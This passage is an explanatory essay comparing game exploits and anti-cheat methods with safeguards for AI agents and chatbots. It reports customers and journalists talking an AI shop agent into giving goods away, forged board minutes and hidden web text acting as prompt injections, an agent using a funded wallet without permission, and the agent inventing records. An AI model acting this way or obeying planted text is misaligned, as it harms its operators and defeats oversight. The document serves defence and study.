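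One such reactor adds the same amount each hour, but the exploiters grew their output faster by spending their profits on more reactors. When CCP finally investigated, it found 232 of these reactors at 178 starbases belonging to seven *corporations*, the game's name for organised groups of players.

The bug had probably existed since starbases arrived in November 2004. Players sent CCP two complaints about it in October 2005 and another in October 2007. Staff treated each as a problem with one player's starbase, and closed one bug report because they couldn't reproduce the fault. Nobody read a fourth complaint for five days, until December 7, 2008, according to Svarthol (2008), in *Update regarding the Starbase exploit*. CCP therefore took more than three years to act after the first warning.

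CCP valued the output of the reactors it found at 6.7 trillion ISK, the game's currency, after running costs. It estimated the total profit, including older reactors, at between 6 and 12 trillion. CCP noted that 6.7 trillion was only about 0.7% of the 964 trillion ISK that players traded on the market in 2008. That comparison makes the exploit look smaller than it was, because the same goods and money can change hands many times in a year. The exploiters also concentrated on a few expensive materials, whose prices fell during 2008 as the exploiters expanded their operation.

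A report like *Habitat*'s would probably have missed this exploit. The reactors created minerals, which the exploiters sold to players for existing ISK, so the money supply needn't have changed. Demand for the minerals was already growing, which helped to hide the extra supply from staff who watched general market trends. A check on the minerals themselves would have worked better. After the discovery, CCP's programmers quickly wrote a database query that listed every reactor that reported output without having supplies. They could have run the same query every day since 2004.

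CCP staff flew to all 178 starbases and blew them up. The company banned 134 accounts, including some that had only moved the goods or laundered the money, and removed large ships, blueprints and ISK. It didn't restore the game to an earlier state, which would have erased at least months of everyone's progress.

Honest producers of the materials had already lost income to competitors with no mineral costs. When CCP stopped the exploit, buyers lost the low prices they had benefited from. The price of the Deimos, a popular cruiser, rose from around 85 million ISK to about 95 million, partly because speculators bought as soon as they heard the news. Two of the seven corporations had also sold their proceeds to other players for real money, which CCP couldn't take back by deleting anything in the game.

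### What it cost to stop *New World*'s trade

Amazon reacted much faster when players duplicated gold in its online game *New World* in 2021. The first bug came with an update that let players move characters between servers, and Amazon warned exploiters within hours, according to PC Gamer's *Amazon will ban New World players exploiting gold duplication bug*. When another possible exploit appeared, Amazon switched off every way of moving wealth, including trades between players, guild treasuries, currency transfers and trading posts, according to PC Gamer's *Amazon disables New World 'wealth transfers' to fight gold dupe exploit*.

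The freeze kept duplicated gold from spreading, but it also stopped honest business. Digital Trends expected income to drop sharply for both players and their companies, which depend on taxes from trade. The freeze also created a new bug that could produce gold when players who governed towns paid for upgrades, a normal part of the job. PC Gamer's *Players are accidentally triggering New World's latest gold duplication exploit* quotes a post by one such player, who had tried to pay for an upgrade about ten times before noticing a pile of fake money in the company's account, and who asked whether this would get them into trouble.

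Amazon turned transfers back on about a week later, but soon shut the economy down again when players found a way to duplicate valuable trophies. Exploiters had manipulated the messages their computers sent to the server, according to an Amazon statement quoted in PC Gamer's *New World permabans over 1200 accounts for duping exploits*. On November 2 Amazon banned the worst offenders, which removed more than 80% of the duplicated value. By November 15 it had removed 98% of the rest, as GameSpot's *Amazon Has Banned More Than 1,200 New World Cheaters Following Economy Shutdowns* reports. If both figures measure value, about 0.4% was left. MMO Fallout's *New World Permabans 1660 Cheaters* (2021) reports that Amazon let players who had stumbled on the bug without exploiting it keep the remaining items.

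According to *New World Disables Trading Due To A New Exploit*, Amazon also temporarily banned a few hundred accounts during the cleanup while it checked its data on the trophies and a trade exploit, and some of their owners had done nothing wrong. Amazon said the duplicates had done the most harm to players pursuing the best equipment.

### Going back to an earlier state

Restoring a whole game world from a saved copy, known as a *rollback*, erases more of honest players' progress the longer the operator waits. If 50,000 people play for an average of two hours a day, a one-day rollback erases 100,000 hours of play, and a one-week rollback erases 700,000. Rollbacks are therefore practical mainly when the operator notices the exploit quickly.

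Operators still roll back servers when a new update clearly caused the problem. Artificial Core, the studio behind *Corepunk*, restored its servers to their state before patch 0.96 after a crafting change let players copy items, according to MMOHuts' *Corepunk rolls back servers after duping exploit tied to patch 0.96*. The developer of *Dune: Awakening* rolled back only five of its worlds and promised packages of items to cover players' losses, according to a notice copied by CommunityOne's *Dune*.

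An alternative is to roll back only the exploiters. Supercell's *Keycards Exploit* (2026) describes rolling back each exploiter's keycards and the progress made with them, along with bans that depended on how much each player had taken. This spares everyone else but requires records good enough to show who gained what. Goodgame Studios identified an exploit at the end of 2024 and acted on it in March 2025. Its *Tool Duplication Exploit* (2025) reports that thousands of players had copied billions of defensive tools, and that the company returned each exploiter's stock to its earlier level. Resetting the stock doesn't change the results of battles in which players had already used the copied tools.

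Restoring only part of a world can also create duplicates. Suppose Ann gives Bob a sword, and the operator restores Ann's account to the previous day's state without changing Bob's. Both now have the sword. Something like this may explain why someone would crash a game on purpose. In *A Message Regarding Bug Abuse* (2021), Jagex alleged that a *RuneScape* content creator's accounts had been used to crash game worlds and duplicate items and wealth, which would then be sold for real money.

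Individual rollbacks also get harder with time, because exploiters spend and sell what they gain. In another *EVE* case, five players used the rules of faction warfare to make trillions of ISK, worth about $175,000, and reported the problem only after exploiting it for two weeks. Engadget's *CCP addresses EVE faction warfare exploit, players punished* reports that CCP decided to remove all their gains and leave their accounts open, partly because manipulating markets had always been legal in the game. CCP could hardly have removed the starbase profits as cleanly after they had circulated for years.

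### An AI shopkeeper

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, put an AI agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, which they called Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over a workplace chat service, while people restocked the fridge.

Most of the customers worked for Anthropic, and they immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. It refused requests for dangerous substances, but customers easily talked it into discounts. It handed out discount codes, lowered quoted prices for people who mentioned them, and gave away items including a tungsten cube. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, which caused its steepest loss. An employee pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when they were 99% of the customers. Claudius agreed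 and announced an end to discount codes, but brought them back within days.

The *Habitat* players needed only a wrong number in a machine. Claudius's customers could change the number by asking.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. Claudius could always see what it had paid for each item and could collect payment before ordering. It had to look up prices and delivery times before making an offer, and a human had to approve its purchases. Anthropic counted these required procedures among the most effective changes, and weeks with losses largely disappeared.

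A second agent, Seymour Cash, joined as chief executive to supervise Claudius. Discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up revenue entirely. It denied more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Cash would have looked strict to anyone who checked only the discounts. Cash and Claudius ran on the same model, so Cash had many of the same weaknesses, and Anthropic suspects the business became profitable despite its supervision.

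Some employees meanwhile tried to buy gold bars from Claudius below the market price, which is the Crystal Ball trade with real gold.

Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try the shop, as Joanna Stern, who stocked the machine, recounts in an article republished by To Vima. The earlier version started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase on its own, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*. Nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it declared everything free for a day. Another invented a company rule that required Claudius to stop charging, and it cut prices to zero again. Claudius also agreed to buy a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes". By then it was more than $1,000 in the red.

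The newer version, with Cash supervising, held out for a while. Then the reporter with the Soviet story produced forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended Cash's authority and all for-profit sales. Claudius passed them on to Cash, which eventually accepted them, and everything was free again.

The $80 limit wouldn't have prevented much of this even if it had worked perfectly. Thirteen purchases of just under $80 can use up $1,000. More importantly, a limit on purchases doesn't apply to giving snacks away. Nobody could return the snacks, but Stern returned the PlayStation, which may explain why some headlines put the loss in the hundreds of dollars.

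These results don't show how often a well-protected agent would fail, because Anthropic added no special defences against manipulation, the model had fewer guardrails than the one Anthropic sells, and the reporters were trying to break it. The models are also old now. But the customers had an unusually weak motive, since they stood to gain only snacks and a good story.

### A market made of agents

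Both sides of a sale may soon have agents. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft study, built a simulated market to see how such agents behave. In the larger version, 100 agents shopped for customers and 300 represented businesses, such as Mexican restaurants. A shopping agent could search for businesses, ask them questions, receive offers and pay. For each purchase, the researchers calculated

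customer's benefit = value × fit − price

where the fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. They set the value at twice the average price of the items. If a customer wants an $11 plate of flautas and live music, the value is $22. A suitable restaurant that charges $9 leaves the customer $13 better off, while one without live music leaves them $9 worse off.

When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. With an ordinary search, going from three results to 100 cut the customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses even with the longer lists.

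All the models also strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave speed 10 to 30 times as much advantage as quality. A business that discovers this can exploit it by replying instantly with a poor offer, without planting instructions or forging anything. This bias may be weaker in newer models, but the result suggests that operators should look for exploitable habits in their agents as well as for attacks. The market could remove the advantage of speed by collecting offers for a minute and delivering them together in random order.

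### Prompt injection when money is involved

The forged board minutes were close to a prompt injection, since both agents read a planted document and followed it as an order. Criminals have tried the same thing on the open web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to steer visiting agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Cryptocurrency suits the attackers because nobody can normally reverse a transfer, whereas a bank can often reverse a card payment.

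Attempts are much better documented than losses. The *Wall Street Journal* experiment at least produced a figure, but most of the $1,000 had gone before anyone forged a document. Companies have little reason to publish what their agents were tricked into paying, and a fraudulent purchase by an agent can look like an ordinary mistake. The small published sums are therefore not good evidence that the risk is small, especially as people give agents larger budgets.

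Agents can also misuse assets without an attacker. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes a June 2026 incident in which an internal OpenAI model was working on a cryptocurrency trading app. The model needed tokens to pay fees on a test network and couldn't get free ones, so it used a funded wallet without permission. The tokens had little real-world value, but the model could have done the same with a valuable wallet if it had had access to one.

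Shared memory is also an asset, because a false entry can influence everything an agent does later. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists poisoned memory among four ways research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026. Claudius corrupted its own records. It told customers to send money to a payment account it had made up, and its notes once described a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never happened.

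### Limits, reconciliation and refunds

Agents that control assets are similar enough to players in a shared economy for several protections to carry over. **Transfer limits** work because they stop profits from compounding. If *Habitat*'s Pawn Machines had paid each player at most 1,000 Tokens a day, a player could have sold ten dolls for a profit of 250 Tokens and couldn't have sold a Crystal Ball at all. For agents, a rough upper bound is

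largest loss = daily limit per agent × days until someone notices × number of agents

An agent with a daily limit of $500 can lose $500 before the next day's check. If a company runs 1,000 copies of it, a trick that works on one will probably work on all of them and could cost the company $500,000 in the same time, so the company also needs a limit on the total. Each limit has to count everything of value that leaves, including discounts, refunds, store credit and goods, or the losses will move to whatever it omits, as they did under Seymour Cash. The payment system has to enforce the limits, because someone who can persuade an agent not to charge money can also persuade it to exceed its budget.

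*Reconciliation* means comparing two records that ought to agree, such as the stock that came in and the stock that went out. CCP's query did this for reactors. A shop could compare its bank statement with its orders and the contents of the fridge. The comparison is useful only if the agent can't edit both records. Claudius's notes about its imaginary meeting are a good reason not to rely on an agent's own account. Reconciliation is easier in games because the operator's database contains every item in the world, whereas an AI agent's operator may have to ask banks, suppliers and customers for their records.

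Delays make transactions easier to reverse. An agent could, for example, hold large payments for a day and pay only through services that allow refunds. Customers would wait longer, much as *New World* players waited for trade to resume, so the delay should probably apply only to large or unusual payments. Refunds also need limits, because customers could exploit them by keeping the goods and getting their money back. The operator should also save dated copies of the agent's memory, because the agent may use a false entry to write others, and deleting the first would leave the rest in place.

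These measures do little when a chatbot gives someone dangerous information, since the operator can't take it back and a single answer may be enough to cause harm. Reconciling the logs could reveal the leak, but only afterwards. An agent with a budget can also leak information. If it emails a customer list to a stranger, spending limits won't stop it because the email spends no money, so the operator has to restrict which data the agent can read and where it can send that data.

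## Detecting exploits in live use

CCP could have found the *EVE Online* exploiters with one database query, because a reactor that produces materials without supplies contradicts the rules of the game. Most cheating leaves no such contradiction. A player using an aimbot hits many opponents, but so does a very good player. Game operators have developed several ways to tell cheaters from skilled players, and AI operators now use versions of some of them.

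### Known cheats, tampering and unusual play

The most familiar method works like antivirus software. The operator gets a copy of a cheat, picks out a distinctive pattern in it, called a *signature*, and searches players' computers for that pattern. According to the security company NCC Group's overview of anti-cheat methods, developers have to buy the cheat or recover a copy after other players report someone. Signatures therefore work best against cheats with many customers and will usually miss one written for private use. A filter that blocks known jailbreak prompts has much the same strengths and weaknesses.

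*Tamper checks* look for behavior common to cheats. For example, an anti-cheat program can flag an unfamiliar file loaded into the game or another program reading the game's memory. This can expose a cheat nobody has seen before, but harmless programs sometimes do the same things. The operator of a hosted model has little use for tamper checks, because the user holds no part of the model.

*Behavioural detection* examines how a person plays rather than what is on their computer. The simplest version flags statistical outliers, such as players whose aim is too good. Operators can also train a machine-learning system on the matches of known cheaters, using details such as how a player's aim moves before and after each shot. Changing a cheat's code doesn't evade this kind of detection unless the play changes too. But the best players are also outliers, and NCC Group expects cheats to imitate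 them more and more closely until the two are nearly indistinguishable.

Operators also rely on other players, who can report a suspect during a match. An experienced player can often tell that something is wrong without knowing how the cheat works. Some players file false reports out of spite, though, so somebody has to review the reports.

### The trap in *Dota 2*

All these methods can accuse an innocent player. In 2023 Valve, which makes the team game *Dota 2*, used one that almost never should.

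Some Dota players used cheats that read information the game client held but didn't show on screen. Once Valve understood how the cheats worked, it released a patch that added a section of data to the client. Valve said this section "would never be read during normal gameplay", according to Game Developer, but the cheats did read it. PC Gamer's *Valve lured 40,000 Dota cheaters into a trap* reports that Valve banned more than 40,000 accounts in one day as a result. Valve announced the ban on February 21, according to mxdwn Games (2023).

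Security engineers call such a trap a *honeypot*. It gives much stronger evidence of cheating than a high score does, because skill and luck can't make an unmodified client read data it never uses. Valve said it had "extremely high confidence" in every ban. The main risk of a wrongful ban was presumably a mistake in Valve's patch, which Valve could test for in advance.

But Valve had to understand the cheats before it could set the trap, and the trap caught only cheats that read the planted section. The trap also couldn't surprise anyone again after Valve announced it.

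### Why operators wait before they ban

Kotaku Australia quotes Valve as saying that the banned accounts had cheated "over the last few weeks". Valve evidently let them keep playing while it gathered evidence.

Waiting makes sense because cheat makers can learn from a ban what the operator detected. NCC Group observes that they modify a cheat as soon as they know an operator can detect it. Suppose a cheat maker releases a version with one change, and the operator bans its users that evening. The maker knows which change the operator noticed, and can undo it and try another the next day. If the operator bans people only once a month, the maker may have released 20 versions by then, and can't tell from the bans which one led to detection.

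Delaying bans leaves honest players facing cheaters for longer. If each of the 40,000 banned *Dota 2* accounts played one match a day for three weeks, and no two shared a match, cheaters played in 840,000 matches before the bans.

Visible blocks give people who attack AI safeguards the same kind of information. An AI operator has to block a dangerous answer immediately, but it can delay closing the attacker's account.

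### How moderators caught Dream

In 2020, *Minecraft*'s volunteer moderators showed that a game played by Dream, a well-known YouTuber, had been altered, even though they had no access to players' computers. Vice's *Huge 'Minecraft' Streamer 'Dream' Embroiled in Bizarre Speedrunning Scandal* reports that Dream had submitted what was then the fifth-fastest speedrun in its category. The category bans glitches and puts each runner in a randomly generated world, so luck matters a great deal.

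To finish the game, a player needs up to 12 eyes of ender, each made from an ender pearl and powder from a blaze rod. The fastest way to get pearls is to give gold to creatures called piglins, which hand back a random item. Creatures called blazes sometimes drop a rod when they die.

The Minecraft Speedrunning Team's *Dream Investigation Results Official Report* (2020) examined six consecutive livestreams by Dream after two members of the community noticed how lucky he had been. The moderators got the exact odds from the game's files. A piglin gives pearls in about 4.73% of trades (20/423), and a blaze drops a rod half the time. In 262 trades, Dream should have received pearls about 12 times, but he received them 42 times. The 305 blazes he killed should have dropped about 152 rods, but they dropped 211.

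If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least k successes in n attempts is

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, added up from i = k to i = n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i attempts succeed. For the pearls this comes to 1 in 177 billion, the figure that Vice reported as the moderators' result. But that figure treats Dream's six streams as if someone had picked them at random, when people had looked at them precisely because they were lucky. The moderators made three corrections, each time assuming the worst.

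The moderators first allowed for when Dream stopped, because a player who quits after a good day leaves a record that looks luckier than it should. They imagined a dishonest investigator, "Shifty Sam", who checks the odds after every trade and stops counting when they look most damning. They then calculated how often Sam could produce results this extreme within the same number of trades.

Next they allowed for the choice of streams. Dream had streamed 11 times, which gives 66 different sets of consecutive streams. If p is the chance of such luck in one set, the chance of it in at least one of the 66 is at most 1 − (1 − p)⁶⁶. They then repeated the calculation with 1,000 in place of 66, because people might have noticed such luck in any of about 1,000 runners.

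| Chance of luck this good | Pearls | Blaze rods |
|---|---|---|
| Without corrections | 1 in 177 billion | 1 in 114 billion |
| Allowing for when he stopped | 1 in 82 billion | 1 in 21 billion |
| Allowing also for the choice of streams | 1 in 1.2 billion | No correction needed |
| Allowing also for the choice of runner | 1 in 1.2 million | No correction needed |

The moderators examined the rods because of the pearls, not because the rods themselves seemed lucky, so the rods needed only the first correction.

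The moderators then combined the two results using Fisher's method, a standard technique. If q is the product of the two probabilities, the chance of getting a product that small is q(1 − ln q), which here is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵. They multiplied this by 90, because someone hunting for suspicious luck could have chosen any two of about ten kinds of random event, and the Minecraft Speedrunning Team's report gives the final figure as 1 in 7.5 trillion. Multiplying the uncorrected odds would have given 1 in 20 sextillion, so the case was still overwhelming after corrections that weakened it by a factor of about 2.7 billion.

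This figure is an upper limit on the chance that anyone in the community would ever look this lucky if everybody played fairly, not the probability that Dream was innocent. Judging guilt also requires an estimate of how common cheating is, but even if only one runner in a million altered the game this way, cheating would explain the numbers far better than luck. The moderators also searched the game's code for a fault that could have produced the same results and found none. Trades and blaze drops use separate random number generators, so one bug was unlikely to have affected both.

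Dream accused the moderators of targeting him because he was popular. When they asked for his folder of game modifications, he said he had deleted it. He then hired an anonymous astrophysicist, who wrote a 19-page rebuttal. The moderators rejected it and said there was "no feasible, legitimate way" to get those drops, as Smith reports in *Dream’s report on cheating accusations rejected by Minecraft Speedrunning team*. Readers also criticized the rebuttal in the comments on *Dream Investigation Results* (2020), a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science. One objected that it corrected for Dream stopping after successful runs, although the data included the unsuccessful ones. By the commenters' accounts, even the astrophysicist put the odds between one in a million and one in ten million.

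On May 30, 2021, Dream admitted that he had used a forbidden modification in about six streams, but said he hadn't known at the time. According to PC Gamer's *Minecraft speedrunner Dream admits to accidentally cheating in record-setting run*, the modification came from his entertainment videos, where he raised the drop rates to save time, and he had been "99% sure" it wasn't running. The statistics showed that somebody had changed the game, which was enough to reject the run, but they couldn't show whether Dream knew.

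Correcting for how a suspicious speedrunner was selected matters even more when an operator monitors every account. Among a million honest accounts, a one-in-a-million result will turn up about once, and an automatic monitor will flag it.

### Five thousand innocent conversations a day

AI operators face a harsher version of this problem because attackers are so rare. Suppose people have a million conversations a day with a model, and 100 of them are malicious. A classifier catches 99% of the malicious ones and has a *false-positive rate* of 0.5%, which means that it wrongly flags one innocent conversation in 200. Each day it flags

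100 × 0.99 = 99 malicious conversations

999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000 innocent conversations

Only about 2% of the flagged conversations are malicious, even though the classifier is right more than 99% of the time. Reading them all at five minutes each would take the operator about 425 person-hours a day.

Catching every attack would hardly change this, because it would flag only one more malicious conversation a day. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would leave about 1,000 innocent conversations flagged. The operator would have to cut the rate to 0.01%, or one in 10,000, before it flagged about as many malicious conversations as innocent ones.

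An AI operator usually can't add up weak evidence about one person by multiplying probabilities, as the *Minecraft* moderators did. The moderators could do this because each blaze drops rods regardless of what the last one did, whereas a user's flags aren't independent, since people tend to ask about the same subjects repeatedly. If each conversation had an independent 0.5% chance of triggering a flag, an innocent user with 40 conversations a month would have only about a 1 in 560,000 chance of getting five or more. That figure is too low for a vaccine researcher whose first question triggers the classifier, because later questions will probably trigger it all week.

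### The safety margin in Claude Fable 5

Despite these numbers, an operator may reasonably choose to flag more innocent people. Let p be the chance that a request is harmful, H the cost of answering a harmful request and F the cost of blocking an innocent one. Blocking is the better choice when

p × H > (1 − p) × F

If H is 1,000 times F, the operator should block any request with more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful. Among blocked requests close to that threshold, about 999 out of 1,000 are innocent.

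Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a policy of this kind. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these requests the *safety margin*. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A weaker Claude model still answers the blocked requests, which lowers F and justifies a wider margin.

The margin also gives the operator room for error. A minor jailbreak may get a request slightly past the classifier, but if the request lies within the margin, the answer was probably harmless anyway. Anthropic puts the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June in this category. Critics might fairly respond that the company decides where the margin ends. The approach also inconveniences honest programmers, since the classifier that Anthropic trained to fix one bypass flagged more harmless requests during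 routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the margin was widest for biology, where Fable 5 launched with almost all questions blocked. The company considered holding the model back until it had a better classifier, but estimated that this would delay everyone's access by weeks or months.

On August 7, Anthropic eased the restriction after rewriting the rules for what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in more detail, consulting experts and retraining the classifier. In its tests, this cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. People could now ask Fable 5 about lab results or symptoms, but virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so professional biologists still couldn't use it for much of their work.

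An 85% cut would reduce the 5,099 daily flags in the invented example to about 765. Even if those still included all 99 malicious conversations, 87% would be innocent. To judge whether the change was worthwhile, an outsider would also need to know how many more harmful requests now get through. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and sensitive research questions, which is reassuring, but it doesn't give a figure.

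### How detectors age

A detector that works at launch gradually gets worse as attackers change their methods. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured this in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* with 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and did not update it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

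They then retrained the detector every week on that week's prompts, treating its own labels of harmless or malicious as correct. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with about 4% for the one they didn't retrain. It did as well as a detector retrained on human labels. Piet and colleagues say this worked because jailbreaks changed slowly, so each week's looked enough like the previous week's for the detector to recognise them.

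The method needed enough human labels to start with. When it began with one week of labels instead of a month, a detector that retrained on its own predictions did slightly worse than one that never retrained, at a 1% false-positive rate. The method also did poorly on unfamiliar attacks. In tests on two kinds of machine-generated jailbreak that weren't in its training data, it caught only 10% and 14% of those that had produced harmful answers.

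A second system did better on these, catching 51% and 79%. When a suspicious prompt had produced a harmful answer, the system tested whether the same wording would also make a model answer other forbidden questions. It identified jailbreaks by their effects, much as a tamper check identifies cheats. Its performance stayed constant over the ten months, but it made more mistakes on familiar jailbreaks than the retrained detector did.

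These results probably overstate how well self-training would work in live use. About one in six prompts in the data was a jailbreak. With a 99.7% catch rate and a 0.1% false-positive rate, the detector would label about 3,890 real jailbreaks and 20 harmless prompts as malicious, so nearly all of those labels would be right. In the example with a million conversations, the same error rates would lead it to label about 100 conversations as malicious correctly and 1,000 wrongly. A detector retrained on those labels would mostly learn to flag innocent people. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers didn't adapt to the detector, and the data are now three years old.

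In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for ESP Cheater Simulation*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) dropped the assumption that attackers' behavior is fixed. They used two toy games. In the first, a player collects items on a grid. An honest player sees only the nine squares ahead, while a cheater sees the whole board. The second is blackjack, where the cheater can see every card. A detector uses the record of each game to estimate the chance that the player cheated.

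The simulated cheater learns when to use its extra knowledge and when to play like an honest player. It tries to maximize

expected reward + λ × log(1 − D)

where D is the detector's estimate and λ sets how much the cheater cares about avoiding detection. The detector retrains at the same time.

When λ was small, the detector did better than it had against a cheater that never adapted, because it was exposed to more varied cheating. When λ reached 1, the detector could barely tell cheaters from honest players, scoring between 0.5 and 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At a score of 0.6, the cheater still kept about 30–40% of an undisguised cheater's advantage. Detectors that weren't retrained did worse and let the cheater keep more of its advantage for the same risk.

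The detector caught hardly anyone, but it made cheaters give up 60–70% of what they could have gained. Hiding should also be harder for real cheaters than for the simulated one, which could see the detector's exact estimate after every game. Real players see at most whether they have lost their account, and when bans are delayed, they don't find that out for weeks. Park and colleagues suggest judging players over many games instead of one. The *Minecraft* moderators did something similar when they looked across many trades and found a pattern that no single trade would have shown.

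### No record of fair play

The evidence against Dream was so strong because the moderators knew exactly what honest play looks like. A commenter on the statistics blog pointed out that most applied statisticians have to guess at a model of the world, but here anyone could read the correct one in the game's code. Valve had an equally firm standard, since *Dota 2* never reads the planted data in normal play.

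There is no record of how often honest people ask a chatbot about toxins. Dishonest people can also ask the same questions. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A request for help with that work could look much like a request for help with a poison, and people who intend harm can present their work as ordinary research. Reading the conversation more carefully won't always show who intends harm, which is partly why Anthropic wants to give biologists fuller access through separate programmes for trusted users.

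AI operators also can't rely on victims to report attacks. In a shooter, the victims of an aimbot are in the match and can report it, but the victim of a jailbreak is usually somewhere else and may never learn that a model was involved. The operator usually doesn't see what the user does with an answer either, so a malicious conversation that the classifier missed looks just like an innocent one in the logs. This makes the classifier's miss rate very hard to measure.

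Outsiders can't help much with detection either, because conversations with AI models are private, as they should be. Privacy rules kept Piet and colleagues from using real traffic, so they had to build their data from public collections. Dream, by contrast, played on public livestreams, so two viewers could count his trades and anyone could check their work.

Operators have a better standard when a model works as an agent with a defined job. An agent that books flights has no reason to open the payroll records, so its operator could place a false password there and raise an alarm if the agent tried to use it. This would work much like Valve's trap. An alarm wouldn't show whether an attacker had planted an instruction or the agent had strayed from its job on its own, but the operator would have good reason to stop it in either case.

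## Repairing a system while people are using it

An operator that detects an exploit has to close it, usually while honest people keep using the system. Game developers do this with a *patch*, a change to the program that they send to players or install on their own servers. AI companies also have to repair models while people are using them, but they rarely know exactly what they are repairing.

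### What a patch does

A patch works best when someone has located the fault. The *Habitat* operators, for example, stopped the doll trade by correcting two prices. After such a fix, the programmer can replay the inputs that used to trigger the exploit and confirm that they no longer do.

A patch can also break other parts of the program that rely on the behaviour it changes. Suppose a programmer fixes the Koopa race by making the game show delayed messages only if Mario is still near the character speaking. That would stop the zero-second finish, but it might also silence a character who is meant to call to Mario from across a valley. Some patches create new exploits, such as the *New World* update that let players duplicate gold.

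A patch also does not reach copies that people already own. In 1997 Nintendo removed the backwards long jump from *Super Mario 64* in a revised Japanese edition, the Shindou edition. The glitch lets Mario build up enough speed to pass through a locked door, and speedrunners who need it play an earlier edition.

Players often give different versions of a game their own categories. *Minecraft* leaderboards separate runs by version, so a player on an old version competes against others with the same advantages. Version 1.16.1 remains the favourite partly because the next version made piglins give out ender pearls less often and in smaller numbers. The two releases of *Wind Waker* also have separate records.

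A patch often just creates another category for speedrunners, who can keep playing the old version. Unrepaired copies of an open-weight model also stay in use, with more harmful results. The operator of an online game or hosted model can move everyone to the new version, but an operator that still serves older models has to repair those too.

### Two patches for *The Finals*

Cheat sellers need their products to work on the current version of a game, so a patch can hurt them even if it doesn't stop them for good. Collins and colleagues measured this by recording for 37 days what nine cheat-selling sites told customers about the status of their cheats. The data include 17 cheats for *The Finals*, an online shooter.

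Half of the monitored cheats for the game went down within a day of a small update, hotfix 1.4.1. Patch 1.5.0 followed a few days later, with upgrades to the game's anti-cheat policy mentioned in its notes. Five cheats then went offline for two to seven days before the sellers brought them back.

Sellers therefore lost between 10 and 35 days of service in total to the second patch. If all 17 cheats were on sale for the full 37 days, that is at most about 6% of the 629 days of service they could have offered. Over the whole period, the average cheat for *The Finals* was up 83% of the time. A customer willing to switch cheats could have had a working one more often than that, because at least one cheat for the game never went down.

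The timing suggests that the patches caused the outages but doesn't show how. A cheat often reads information from particular places in the game's memory, and an update unrelated to cheating can move it. The sellers also wrote the status reports, and they have reasons both to withdraw a cheat that would get their customers banned and to make their service look reliable.

### Why a model is harder to repair

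A language model has no line of code that its developer can correct to stop a harmful answer, so the usual repair is more training. The developer shows the model examples of the attack and adjusts its weights until it refuses them. Since the model uses the same weights for everything else, the adjustment also changes how it answers other people.

A toy model shows which other requests will change. Suppose a model gives each request a refusal score by adding up weights for three features, namely whether the request mentions security flaws, whether it asks for working code, and whether it is written as a story:

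score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

Each x is 1 if the request has that feature and 0 if it doesn't. To make the model refuse a reported attack x, the developer raises the weight of every feature the attack has by a small step η. The score of any other request y then rises by

η × (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + x₃y₃)

which is the step multiplied by the number of features the two requests share.

If the step is 0.5 and an attack has all three features, the repair raises the attack's score by 1.5. An honest programmer's request for code to test a security fix shares two of those features, so its score rises by 1. If the attacker drops the story and avoids mentioning security, the reworded attack shares only one feature and its score rises by 0.5, so the model now rates the programmer's request as more suspicious than the new attack.

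Real models have billions of weights and learn their own features, but they have the same problem. Training a model on one request also changes how it responds to requests it represents similarly, whether or not their purposes are similar. Developers can protect honest users by adding harmless requests to the training examples, but they have to think of the right ones.

Checking a repair to an AI model is also harder than checking a game fix by replaying the glitch. By the rule of three, a developer needs about 300 failed attempts in a row to show that an attack now works less than 1% of the time, and that result applies only to the wording tested.

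More systematic training can still help a lot. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes training a model against a second model that kept learning to attack it. The study then tested the trained model with established automated attacks. Two methods that write readable prompts succeeded 45% and 49% of the time against the original model, but 7% and 10% of the time against the trained one. A third method, which the training wasn't mainly designed to resist, fell from 62% to 25%. These attacks adapted to the trained model, but no attacker had months to train specifically against it.

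### KataGo and the ring of stones

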